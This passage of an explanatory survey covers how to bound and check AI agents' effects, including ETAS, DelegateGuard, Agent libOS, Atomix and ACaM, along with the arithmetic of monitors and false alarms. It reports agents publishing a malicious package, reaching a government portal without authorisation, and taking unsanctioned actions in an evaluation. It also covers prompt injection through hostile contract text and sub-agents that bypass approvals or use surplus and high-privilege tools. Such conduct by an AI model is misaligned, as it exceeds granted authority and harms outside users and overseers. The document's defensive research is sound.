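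People can also be wrong about whether an effect is simulated. Tan and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 had information that it was working in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package that affected outside users to PyPI, the public index of Python software. A rule forbidding every request to publish would have applied whether or not the network was real.

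### How Tan and colleagues tested ETAS

Tan and colleagues tested part of Nomo, a coding agent they wrote in ETAS. Local handlers supplied the model's replies and the tools' results, so the tests did not use a language model. The program finished normally in four of the ten scripted scenarios and refused at the expected point in the other six.

They also gave the compiler six short programs about approvals and patches. It accepted the two correct ones, including one with a dry run. It rejected the other four. One lacked an approval, one placed the approval after the write, one made a forbidden write inside a dry run, and one wrote outside the declared row.

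Tan and colleagues wrote the agent, the scenarios and the faulty programs themselves, so the tests show that the compiler handles the cases its designers had in mind, but not how many errors it would catch in other people's agents. The compiler accepted or rejected all six short programs outright, so these programs did not exercise the residual monitor. They tested cases that need the monitor in a separate Python model of the rules. The model's monitors also agreed with a direct reading of the rules in 419,712 comparisons.

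The proofs for ETAS assume complete mediation and a host whose operations cause no unreported effects. This is close to the second of Hu and colleagues' conditions, so ETAS also depends on an accurate description of the outside world.

### Checking the code of other people's tools

ETAS works for programs written in its own language, but many agents use tools that strangers wrote in other languages. The model chooses among them by reading short descriptions, which may be wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also reports the size of each file to an outside server. That report could be a leak for someone working on confidential code.

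Their system, a prototype from Brown University, analyses the tool's code and produces a synopsis, a short list of the effects the tool might cause. The synopsis for this tool includes writing to the file system and the network. When the model requests the tool, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for that call. If the user's code is confidential, the policy forbids network writes, so the engine refuses the call before the tool starts.

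The synopsis cannot specify which file the tool will write, because the model supplies the path at runtime. If the policy permits writes only in the user's workspace, an engine with only the synopsis would have to refuse every write. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to replace each ordinary write with a version that checks the path first. They call these versions fine-grained sandboxes. The user's side sends the limits for each call with its arguments, so two users of one tool server can have different limits at the same time.

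A careless developer might leave out a sandbox or fail to pass on the user's limits. Before the run, a second analysis looks for effects outside any sandbox and for instructions that might alter the limits before they reach one. This analysis provides evidence of complete mediation, while the sandbox checks each write during the run.

The analysis has to cover the code that the server actually runs, which is the fourth of Hu and colleagues' conditions. For a remote server, Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which security hardware certifies which program is running. They say a full system needs this, but do not list it among the parts of their prototype.

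They compared four arrangements in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful variant:

- A developer asks the agent to save a key in the project folder and to edit a settings file elsewhere. In the harmful variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- A developer works on confidential code. In the harmful variant, the tool secretly reports its usage.
- A developer asks the agent to publish a project. In the harmful variant, one of its files contains a secret key.

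| Protection | Intended versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful variants blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with fine-grained sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

Code analysis alone failed in the first scenario, where it had to block all writes. The fixed sandbox blocked the edit to the settings file because such edits are usually suspicious. It also could not distinguish a harmless upload from one that contained the key.

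Three scenarios are too few to estimate how well the combination works in general. Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and assumed that a correct policy was available for every call, so they did not test the difficult job of writing one. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, where effects are comparatively easy to trace. Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals for Python and JavaScript, which many tools are written in. The analysis also does not extend into shell commands or web services, so the system has to rely on runtime limits alone there.

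### Several limits on one request

After deployment, some agents load new instructions, write their own tools, start other agents and save copies of themselves. An analysis of the original program will not cover these additions. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for such agents, built on the principle that an agent may change what it can ask for without changing what it has permission to affect.

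Agent libOS allows an operation only if the process making the request is still active and the request passes every one of these limits:

- **Capability.** The process holds a capability for this operation on this resource.
- **Task ceiling.** The operation lies within the maximum that the developer set for the task, if there is one.
- **Policy or approval.** A fixed rule allows the operation, or a person approves it.
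- **Budget.** The process has enough of its allowance left, for example of model calls or bytes written.
- **Trusted operation.** The request goes through one of the runtime's own functions, which identifies the actual resource.

Permission under one limit does not override another limit. Suppose a malicious invoice leads the agent to ask the bookkeeper for permission to email the ledger, and she clicks "yes" without reading the request. The agent still cannot send the email because it has no capability for sending mail. Conversely, a broad capability left over from another job does not raise the ceiling for the current job.

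Data that leaves the system has to pass a second test. The runtime labels data by sensitivity and keeps a list of destinations and the highest sensitivity each may receive. For some destinations, a person can approve a single transfer of sensitive data, and the approval covers only the exact contents.

In this design, developers can set some limits in advance, such as the task ceiling, but the runtime applies all of them when the agent makes a request. A newly written tool is therefore subject to the same limits as an old one. If the agent restores an earlier copy of itself, it does not regain permissions it has since lost, because the runtime intersects the saved permissions with the current ones.

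Zhang reports that all 33 scripted tasks succeeded, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. In 12 workflows with a real model, all runs were safe and completed their tasks. He describes these results as specific to the model and provider he tested. He does not claim the runtime is as strong as a kernel sandbox, because a trusted tool server still runs as an ordinary program under the user's account.

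### Passing permissions to another agent

Delegation can undo a limit that works well for a single agent. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Goose, an open-source coding agent. A user's session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran them without asking.

Attenuation prevents this if the harness applies it to everything that the first agent hands on. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a mediator that does so for data. Each permission, which they call a grant, names its holder and specifies a purpose, the labels of the data the holder may move, the operations, the destinations, and how many further levels of delegation it permits. An agent may create a grant for another agent only if

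*L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S* and *d*′ < *d*

where *L*, *O* and *S* are the first agent's labels, operations and destinations, *d* is its remaining depth, and the marked letters belong to the new grant. The new purpose must also fall within the old one. Since no step can add anything, the destinations of the last agent in a chain are always a subset of those in the user's original grant. The harness makes this check while the agents are running, but the result is a capability bound for the new agent.

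Their main example is an agent that summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting. A hostile clause in the contract tells the formatting agent to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks three ways for this to go wrong:

- The formatting agent tries to send the text itself. The address is not among its destinations.
- It tries to create another agent that may use the address. The new grant would be broader than its own.
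- The user cancels the task, but the formatting agent is still waiting in a queue and later tries to act. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so the action fails.

Types could enforce part of this before the run. Odersky and colleagues suggest that one agent could give another a subset of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject code that exceeds them, but they have not evaluated the idea. A cancellation depends on something the user does during the run, so only a runtime check can account for it.

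### What DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five office workflows. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed the 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers point out that any correct implementation would do this, because every attack falls outside the grant. They then had two small models read the hostile text. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions.

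In longer conversations, where agents could revise their plans after a refusal, 38 of 45 attacks leaked data without DelegateGuard and 9 with it. The nine leaks with DelegateGuard all came from one workflow, in which an agent reviews code that contains a secret security flaw. The agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read, so an attacker only has to get the secret into the comment.

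They prove that no mediator of this type can prevent such leaks. Its decision depends on the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but not on the contents, so if it allows a harmless comment, it also allows one that contains the secret. Blocking every message with secret content would stop the leaks, but in their tests a monitor that did this also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

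A simple list of permitted destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard in a test of 26 attacks designed around the limits. With no protection, 18 of the attacks leaked data, and with either the list or DelegateGuard, 3 did. DelegateGuard did better in two further tests of five attacks each. It refused all ten, while the list allowed every action that followed a cancellation and every attempt to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. However, DelegateGuard needs accurate labels to detect the wrong data. In the adaptive tests, the agent declared the labels itself, and an agent that declared no labels would pass this part of the check.

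The original grant matters most. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The attacks that followed a cancellation still failed. Several other mistakes in setting up the grant, such as omitting the send operation, blocked all legitimate work instead.

### Dividing up the invoice agent's rules

Suppose the invoice agent writes programs in a language like Scala or ETAS, and the company adds three rules to those it already has. The agent must ask the bookkeeper before each payment, must not send out suppliers' confidential records, and must match each payment to a purchase order. The rules divide as follows:

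| Rule | Settled beforehand | Left to the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Use only three operations: read invoices, write to the ledger, pay | The list of operations | Refusing any other request |
| Stay inside the invoice and ledger folders | Which folders | Whether this path lies inside one |
| Keep confidential records from leaving | Which code may handle them, through types | The limits on any external command |
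| Ask before paying | The order, if every branch of the program asks first | The order on doubtful branches, and whether she approved this payment |
| Pay only approved suppliers | Nothing | Whether this payee is on the current list |
| Pay at most 10,000 euros a day | Nothing | The running total |
| Match the purchase order | Nothing | Whether this amount equals the amount ordered |

The last three rules depend on information that is not in the program: the current list of suppliers, the day's earlier payments, and the amount on an invoice that nobody has read yet. A proof could still show that every payment goes through the mediator that checks this information.

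The rule that a program must ask the bookkeeper before paying is enforced partly at compile time and partly at run time. If the program asks on every branch, the compiler can prove that asking comes before payment, and the mediator only has to check the bookkeeper's answer. If one branch asks and another goes straight to the payment, the compiler keeps a residual monitor, which stops any run that takes the second branch before money leaves the bank. Neither check ensures that one approval covers only one payment, so the mediator must also use up each approval when it allows the payment.

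Much less can be settled in advance when an agent makes separate tool calls, because there is no program whose branches a compiler could examine. The harness can still fix the three operations and the two folders, and it can analyse the bank tool's code. The mediator has to check every call to enforce the order of asking and paying and the rules for confidential data.

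## Why stop a harmful effect before it happens instead of detecting it afterwards?

The arguments for prevention are that some effects are permanent, agents act faster than people respond, a refused operation leaves the world unchanged, and nobody may ever notice the damage. A company without bounds and effect checks could instead let the invoice agent do anything the bookkeeper's account permits, log every operation, and have software or people search the log for trouble. Nobody would have to write rules in advance, and no legitimate payment would wait for a decision.

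### Effects that cannot be undone

If the agent emails the ledger to a stranger, an alarm one second later cannot make the stranger forget it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, turn this point into a theorem. They suppose that irreversible acts happen instantly, at an average rate *λ*, and that nothing a monitor does can change that rate. The probability of at least one such act in a period *T* is then

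1 − e^(−*λT*)

however many monitors there are and however fast they work. If an agent makes one irreversible mistake per 1,000 hours on average, the probability of a mistake in 100 hours is 9.5 percent, with or without monitoring. The only way to lower it is to reduce *λ*, for example by removing the action from the agent's reach.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about the rate. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption fails if there is a delay between the start of an act and the point where it becomes final, as with a settlement delay or a confirmation step. They count such delays as prevention, along with the hard limits that trading firms apply before an order reaches the market. A mediator also counts as prevention because it holds each request before the effect occurs. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on alarms, and it sets no limit on effect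 checks.

Many effects are only partly reversible. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares a cancelled draft order, a completed supplier order and a signed long-term contract, which leave very different losses after the company has recovered what it can. For the invoice agent, the argument for prevention is strong for an email that discloses the ledger but weak for a wrong ledger entry, which the bookkeeper can correct in a minute.

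### Agents act faster than people

If somebody takes five minutes to respond to an alarm, an agent that performs one operation a second carries out 300 more in that time. A single agent may be slower, because the model takes time to write each call, but fifty agents that each act every fifty seconds together reach the same rate. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by security specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services, who measure exposure in minutes although agents act in milliseconds.

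This argument is weaker against automatic responses. The same guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses some threshold, without waiting for a person. Nagaraj and Lee give a condition for such a response to work. Let *D* be the average time the monitor takes to detect that the agent has begun to misbehave, *R* the time it takes to react, and *E* the time the agent needs to cross a safe limit. The monitor can keep the agent within the limit only if

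*D* + *R* < *E*

They estimate the detection time as

*D* = *Δ* (1/2 + ln(1/*α*) / *I*)

where *Δ* is the time between the monitor's looks at the agent, *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms, and *I* measures how much evidence each look provides.

In their example, a trading agent starts to take on too much debt and would cross its limit after 20 seconds. The monitor checks ten times a second, with *α* = 0.001 and *I* = 0.2, so it detects the problem after about 3.5 seconds and reacts 0.05 seconds later, well before the limit is crossed. If it checked only every 30 seconds, detection would take about 17 minutes by the same formula. Lowering *α* to one in a million to reduce false alarms roughly doubles the detection time *D*, to 7 seconds.

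These numbers are illustrative, but they show which harms an automatic monitor can stop. Debt builds up gradually, so the monitor has time to intervene. A single payment to the wrong account happens without warning, and *E* is effectively zero.

### Two incidents from 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, after another 29 days. The agency's staff saw the email about a day and a half later.

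The agent read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The company discovered the access only because a separate incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, led it to review old training and evaluation runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it handled the response.

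Even after a review, the people responsible can be unsure what happened. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, according to Anews, the company said the agent had accessed credentials, among other things.

A shorter delay occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour, so most of the delay came before the alarm. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it noted that in several cases success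 or failure depended on whether a person was paying attention.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and the agents did not break out of their sandbox. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) attributes the incident to a failure of authority rather than of containment, because the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. AISI could have set a tighter bound, since it already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

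Neither incident shows how fast detection can be, because OpenAI found the access by searching old runs and AISI's monitoring was not designed to follow the exercise in real time. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and narrowing network access.

### What a refusal saves

When the mediator refuses an operation, the outside world stays as it was, whereas an operation detected afterwards has to be investigated even if it turns out to have done little damage. In Australia, the Medicare access led to a forensic investigation, a government taskforce and a review by several agencies. AISI had to work with the software-hosting company GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, contact the people affected, and audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

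Refusing an operation prevents only that operation's effects and doesn't undo earlier steps, such as a false "paid" entry in the ledger. A refusal can also cause harm, for example when the mediator wrongly blocks a payment due today and the company pays late.

### Damage that nobody notices

Monitoring often relies on error messages, crashes and complaints, but an operation can break a rule without producing any of these. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this problem in the airline part of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Odersky and colleagues also used. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent asks to cancel a booking that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel, the tool cancels it and reports success. The rules exist only in a document that the model is told to follow.

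In 78 percent of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers then added four gates, small effect checks written in ordinary code. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or refuses it with a reason. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, and another checks baggage changes. A third prevents changes to the number of passengers, and the last requires the agent to read a record before writing to it.

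All 50 tasks ran several times with and without the gates:

| Model | Runs per arrangement | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates also made the smaller model more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all five original runs rose from 8 to 26 percent. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. The result for gpt-5.2 is less certain because nobody has repeated it.

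In one task, the user gives the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. A gate helps here because it checks the booking in the database instead of relying on what the user said. With gates, two models handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while setups without gates succeeded at most once in 16. In another task, however, the agent kept repeating the refused request and failed all five runs.

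Reddy and colleagues also tested gates on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce most of the rules. With gates, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, largely because one faulty gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. The airline result has limits too. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's rules and tested them on the same 50 tasks. Part of the gain may also come from the explanations that the gates return to the agent.

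The experiment also compares gates with running the agent without any checks, not with checks made afterwards. A program that applied the cancellation rule to the database every night would find the same wrongly cancelled bookings, but by then the conversation would be over and the airline might have sold the seat. A gate refuses the cancellation while the agent can still choose another action.

### Harms that no rule covers

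Detection can catch harm that nobody predicted. AISI did not anticipate what its agents would do, and no rule in its test environment forbade it. A general monitor raised the alarm after detecting unusual data leaving a research system. A default-deny policy can also block unforeseen actions, as with the forged signing key, but it cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions it needs. For example, if a supplier adds a little to every bill, each payment may pass every check, but an auditor who compares the year's bills can see the pattern.

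Monitors can miss harmful actions. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations without recording their targets. If the agent stops overwriting a scratch copy and starts overwriting the main version at the same rate, the count does not change. Adding more monitors that only count operations would not help. Software that looks for unusual behaviour must also learn what is usual. Guidance described by Help Net Security recommends collecting at least 30 days of data, starting with the riskiest agents, before tuning detection rules, and those agents are already at work during that time.

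### Harm from permitted steps

Permitted operations can be harmful together even if each is acceptable alone. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents at one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy at once. Every purchase stayed within its agent's limits, but the total loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents and the same company limit, the loss was 48 times the limit.

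There is some evidence that agents act together like this. In records from the AgentDojo tests, a planted instruction led an average of 84 percent of the agents that encountered it to cause the same kind of external effect, even though their tasks differed.

An irreversibility budget limits the total before the money leaves. The runtime assigns each effect a charge *c*, an estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery. To be cautious, it uses an amount that the actual loss should exceed in only 5 percent of cases. It allows the effect only if

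*reserved* + *committed* + *c* ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget, *committed* covers effects that have already happened, and *reserved* covers those that the runtime has approved but not yet completed. The test must succeed for the agent's own budget, its workflow's and the company's. The runtime tests and reserves in one step, like the lock on the invoice agent's daily limit.

In the simulation, the charge is 52 percent of the price, so an order for 15,000 dollars uses 7,800 dollars of the budget. The company's 250,000-dollar budget therefore covers 32 such orders. On average, the company recovers 75 percent of the price and loses 3,750 dollars per order, so 32 orders would cost it 120,000 dollars, or 48 percent of its limit. The simulated losses also averaged 48 percent of the limit, and no run exceeded it.

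Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once the observed losses reach the limit. When losses were observed instantly, total losses ended 3 percent above the limit. With a delay of 50 time steps, as long as the rush itself, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

The budget blocks useful work. It allowed all the routine purchases before the rush but only 14 percent of those during it, and later purchases had to wait for the next budget period. Doubling the budget would allow more purchases, but losses exceeded the company's limit in up to a third of runs with the doubled budget.

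The budget also depends on accurate charges. If the event that triggers the rush also cuts the recovery rate from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceed the limit in 59 percent of runs while the runtime's accounts show nothing wrong. Only comparing the charges with actual losses can reveal the error, so the preventive limit still needs monitoring to keep its charges accurate.

An earlier proposal, *The Controllability Trap* (2026), applies a simpler budget to military agents. Each action has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and a person must reauthorise the agent once the total reaches a limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think adding scores suits occasional actions under human supervision, but not large groups of agents whose losses can rise together.

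### The cost of false alarms

Many monitors use a classifier, a program that estimates whether an operation is harmful. Suppose one operation in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99 percent of harmful operations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million operations, the results are:

| | Operations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

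False alarms outnumber true ones 101 to 1, so less than 1 percent of alarms are correct. The classifier is accurate on both harmful and harmless operations, but harmless operations are so common that the 1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones. To get one false alarm per true alarm, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless operation in 10,000.

If each alarm blocks the operation, the classifier stops 99 harmful operations and 9,999 legitimate ones. Longer tasks are more likely to include a wrongful refusal. If the errors are independent, a task with 100 harmless operations has a 63 percent chance of at least one.

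If alarms only notify someone, both legitimate and harmful operations continue. At one operation a second, there is an alarm roughly every 100 seconds. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each alarm would fall further and further behind, and reviewing all the alarms from the million operations would take about 337 hours. Requiring a person's approval before each flagged operation would prevent the harm, but legitimate work would have to wait for the same reviewer.

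The better choice depends on the size of the possible loss. Let *H* be the average cost of a harmful operation, *s* the share of it that the company can recover after a notification, and *c* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, blocking is cheaper if 99*H*(1 − *s*) is greater than 9,999*c*, which means

*H* > 101*c* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the company 10 euros. If it can never recover a wrong payment, it should block flagged payments when the average harmful payment among them exceeds 1,010 euros. If it can usually recover 90 percent, the threshold rises to 10,100 euros. A flagged payment of 9,000 euros would therefore justify blocking in the first case but only a notification in the second.

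Two classifiers can reduce false alarms if the system acts only when both flag an operation. If their errors were independent, the system would act on about 98 of the 100 harmful operations and 100 of the harmless ones, so roughly half the alarms would be right. In practice, monitors often make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a falsified log misleads every monitor that reads it. In their model, averaging the readings of *N* monitors whose errors have correlation *r* reduces the error variance to *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N* times that of a single monitor. With *r* = 0.5, five monitors reduce it by only 40 percent, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than half.

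Fixed rules can also refuse actions they should allow. Reddy and colleagues compared the gates' refusals with a correct solution to each task. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate were wrong. A faulty rule, unlike a classifier, makes the same mistake each time, so a programmer who finds the mistake can correct it.

### Rolling effects back

If the harness can reverse an effect, it can let the agent continue and undo the work if something goes wrong. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply this idea to tool calls. They group related calls into a transaction, a set of operations that the system accepts or abandons together. Atomix, their system, treats three kinds of effect differently:

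- **Reversible effects**, such as a hotel reservation, happen at once. If the transaction fails, Atomix cancels them, in some cases for a fee.
- **Bufferable effects**, such as writes to a local file, stay in temporary storage until the transaction succeeds.
- **Irreversible effects**, such as emails, wait at a gate until the transaction succeeds. In the meantime, the agent receives a message that the email is in a queue.

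When the agent has made all its calls, Atomix closes the transaction to further operations and waits until no earlier unfinished transaction can still affect the same records. It tracks this by numbering each transaction and keeping a counter for each record, which advances only when all earlier transactions on that record have finished. A transaction can take effect once the counter for every record it used has reached its number.

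The authors tested irreversible effects with 500 emails that the system should not have sent, because a tool failed, for example, or the agent's information was out of date. They compared several ways of handling them:

| Method | Wrong emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
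| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

All five methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Two other methods that hold emails back also prevented every wrong one, though they required more code per tool. The last row shows how much the gate depends on correct labels, because Atomix does not hold back an effect marked as reversible.

Rollback works better when the effects are reversible. In customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, agents with Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind, and agents that returned to a saved state finished 16. Six other methods completed at most 7 percent. Mohammadi and colleagues chose this fault rate to stress the methods, not to represent ordinary conditions.

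Even a successful rollback cannot undo every consequence. A hotel sees the reservation before the agent cancels it, and another customer may have gone elsewhere. The cancellation can also fail. If a transaction includes two irreversible effects, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the first may go through and the second fail. The invoice agent could then pay one supplier but not another, when the transaction was supposed to pay both or neither.

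The gate also helps with detection, because Atomix can run an extra check on the whole transaction before releasing anything. A slow classifier or fraud check then has time to finish while the payment is waiting. Nagaraj and Lee treat this interval before finality as prevention. As with edit automata, delaying the payment works only if the agent can continue without the bank's answer.

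## How tight can the limits be before the agent stops being useful?

A limit on an agent can be too loose or too tight. If the invoice agent is allowed to send email, a malicious invoice may cause it to send the ledger to a stranger. Without that permission, the agent cannot ask a supplier for a missing account number, and the bookkeeper has to write the email herself.

An agent can finish a request only if its bound allows every effect the request needs. Any other effect the bound allows is surplus, which the agent can cause by mistake or an attacker can exploit. A company that sets one bound for all requests must include whatever any of them needs, so a simple request may run with a large surplus. To set a tighter bound, the company must wait until the user states the request, and sometimes until the agent has read the first document.

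### Surplus permissions on phones and in agents

Android developers often list too many permissions in their apps' manifests. In a sample of 940 apps from 2011, about a third requested permissions that their code did not need. Many of the developers seem to have tried to request only what their apps needed, but Android's documentation did not make clear which permissions were necessary. The share of popular apps with surplus permissions later rose.

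Some people who set up tools for agents impose no limits at all. *Exposed by Design* (2026) surveyed internet-facing servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In a pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that were advertised as running operating-system commands and required no password or key, so anyone who could reach one of these servers could use those tools.

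Agents often use surplus permissions, which would do little harm if left unused. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models simulated tools for private data in eight fields, including banking and health care. For each request, it defined the smallest set of tools that the user's literal words required. An agent asked to "check my balance" needs one tool, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest figure, but it also missed more required tools than any other model.

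The wording of the request had the largest effect. The models made almost no surplus calls when requests were precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when the same requests were worded vaguely. They also made more surplus calls when they had more tools to choose from, although each extra tool added fewer than the one before.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the costs of two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the request needs a certain tool, *m* the cost of missing a necessary tool, and *s* the cost of calling a surplus one. Calling the tool is the cheaper choice if *pm* > (1 − *p*)*s*, which means

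*p* > *s* / (*m* + *s*)

If failing to call a necessary tool is nine times as bad as calling an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10 percent chance of being necessary. The models' behaviour fits a low threshold like this, but the experiments do not establish that the models choose tools this way.

A company can apply the same formula to its bound, using its own costs. Suppose 2 percent of requests need mail. If the agent lacks the permission, the bookkeeper spends five euros' worth of time granting it. If the agent has the permission without needing it, one request in 10,000 leads to a disclosure that costs 200,000 euros, an expected loss of 20 euros per request. The threshold is 20/25, or 80 percent, so the company should leave mail out of the bound. Permission to read last year's invoices might have an expected loss of ten cents per request, which puts its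 threshold at about 2 percent. If half of all requests need that permission, the company should include it.

An easy way to obtain a missing permission lowers *m*, which raises the threshold and lets the company start from a tighter bound.

### When agents choose a broader tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents prefer narrow permissions when those are enough for the task. The study used 544 scenarios, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and checked that any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that can also open emails and files.

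Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios even though a suitable low-privilege one was still available. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B but below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A refusal from a mediator may have a similar effect, since it also leaves the model with a failed call and a reason to try something else. The bound therefore has to exclude the high-privilege tool as well.

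*FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of the same tendency in agents' skills, identifies three situations in which models choose too much privilege:

- The broader tool requires fewer arguments.
- The request covers several items, and the model picks a tool that acts on everything instead of using the narrow tool once per item.
- The narrow tool lacks an optional feature that the broader one has.

Developers can address some of these causes by making narrow tools easier to use. If the invoice agent has to pay twelve bills, a tool that accepts a list of twelve approved invoices removes one reason to use general access to the bank account.

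### How ACaM finds out what an agent can do

To measure the surplus, a company has to find out what its agent can do. The tools' descriptions may be wrong, as with the file-writing tool that also sent information to an outside server.

Analysing each tool's code separately can miss a leak. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news tool that stores its access key in a dictionary shared by all the agent's tools. A second tool sends the whole dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences. Both tools work as described, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

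ACaM therefore analyses the source code of the whole agent before anyone runs it. The analysis has five main steps:

1. It divides the code into components, such as the tools and the agent's control loop, and finds the channels that carry data between them, such as files, shared variables and network connections.
2. It labels each channel as public, internal or secret. Fixed rules set a first label, which a language model may raise but not lower.
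3. It traces secrets and untrusted text through the components.
4. It fills in a standard form of 19 properties for each component, such as whether the component reads secrets, starts other programs or communicates with the outside. If the code settles an answer, the language model cannot change it. The model supplies only answers that depend on what the code means, such as whether a test in the code is a check of the user's privileges.
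5. If an answer depends on another component, ACaM records the condition and resolves it when it has the facts about that component.

In the news example, the first tool writes a secret to the shared dictionary. ACaM records that the second tool leaks a secret if some component puts one there, and then finds that the first tool does.

Nearly every answer ACaM gives is YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and starts as UNKNOWN. It stays UNKNOWN if ACaM cannot interpret the code or if the answer depends on input that arrives only during a run, so code that ACaM cannot analyze does not appear safe. A company that builds a bound from the results has to treat UNKNOWN like YES. If ACaM cannot determine whether a tool uses the network, the company can drop the tool or run it in a sandbox without network access.

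If a program assembles a file's path while running, ACaM cannot tell which file the program will open. ACaM labels such files internal by default, because labelling them all secret would produce too many false alarms, so it can miss a secret file. It also handles only Python, and its guarantees do not cover remote services or deliberately obscured code.

Santra and colleagues compared ACaM's answers with their own for 24 agents, 14 of which contained planted leaks. They scored the answers with F1, which counts both missed and false findings and equals 1 for a perfect result. ACaM scored 0.983, the code analysis alone scored 0.934, and language models alone scored 0.814, even with the best of twelve set-ups for each agent. An analysis with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 57 seconds and cost 77 US cents on average.

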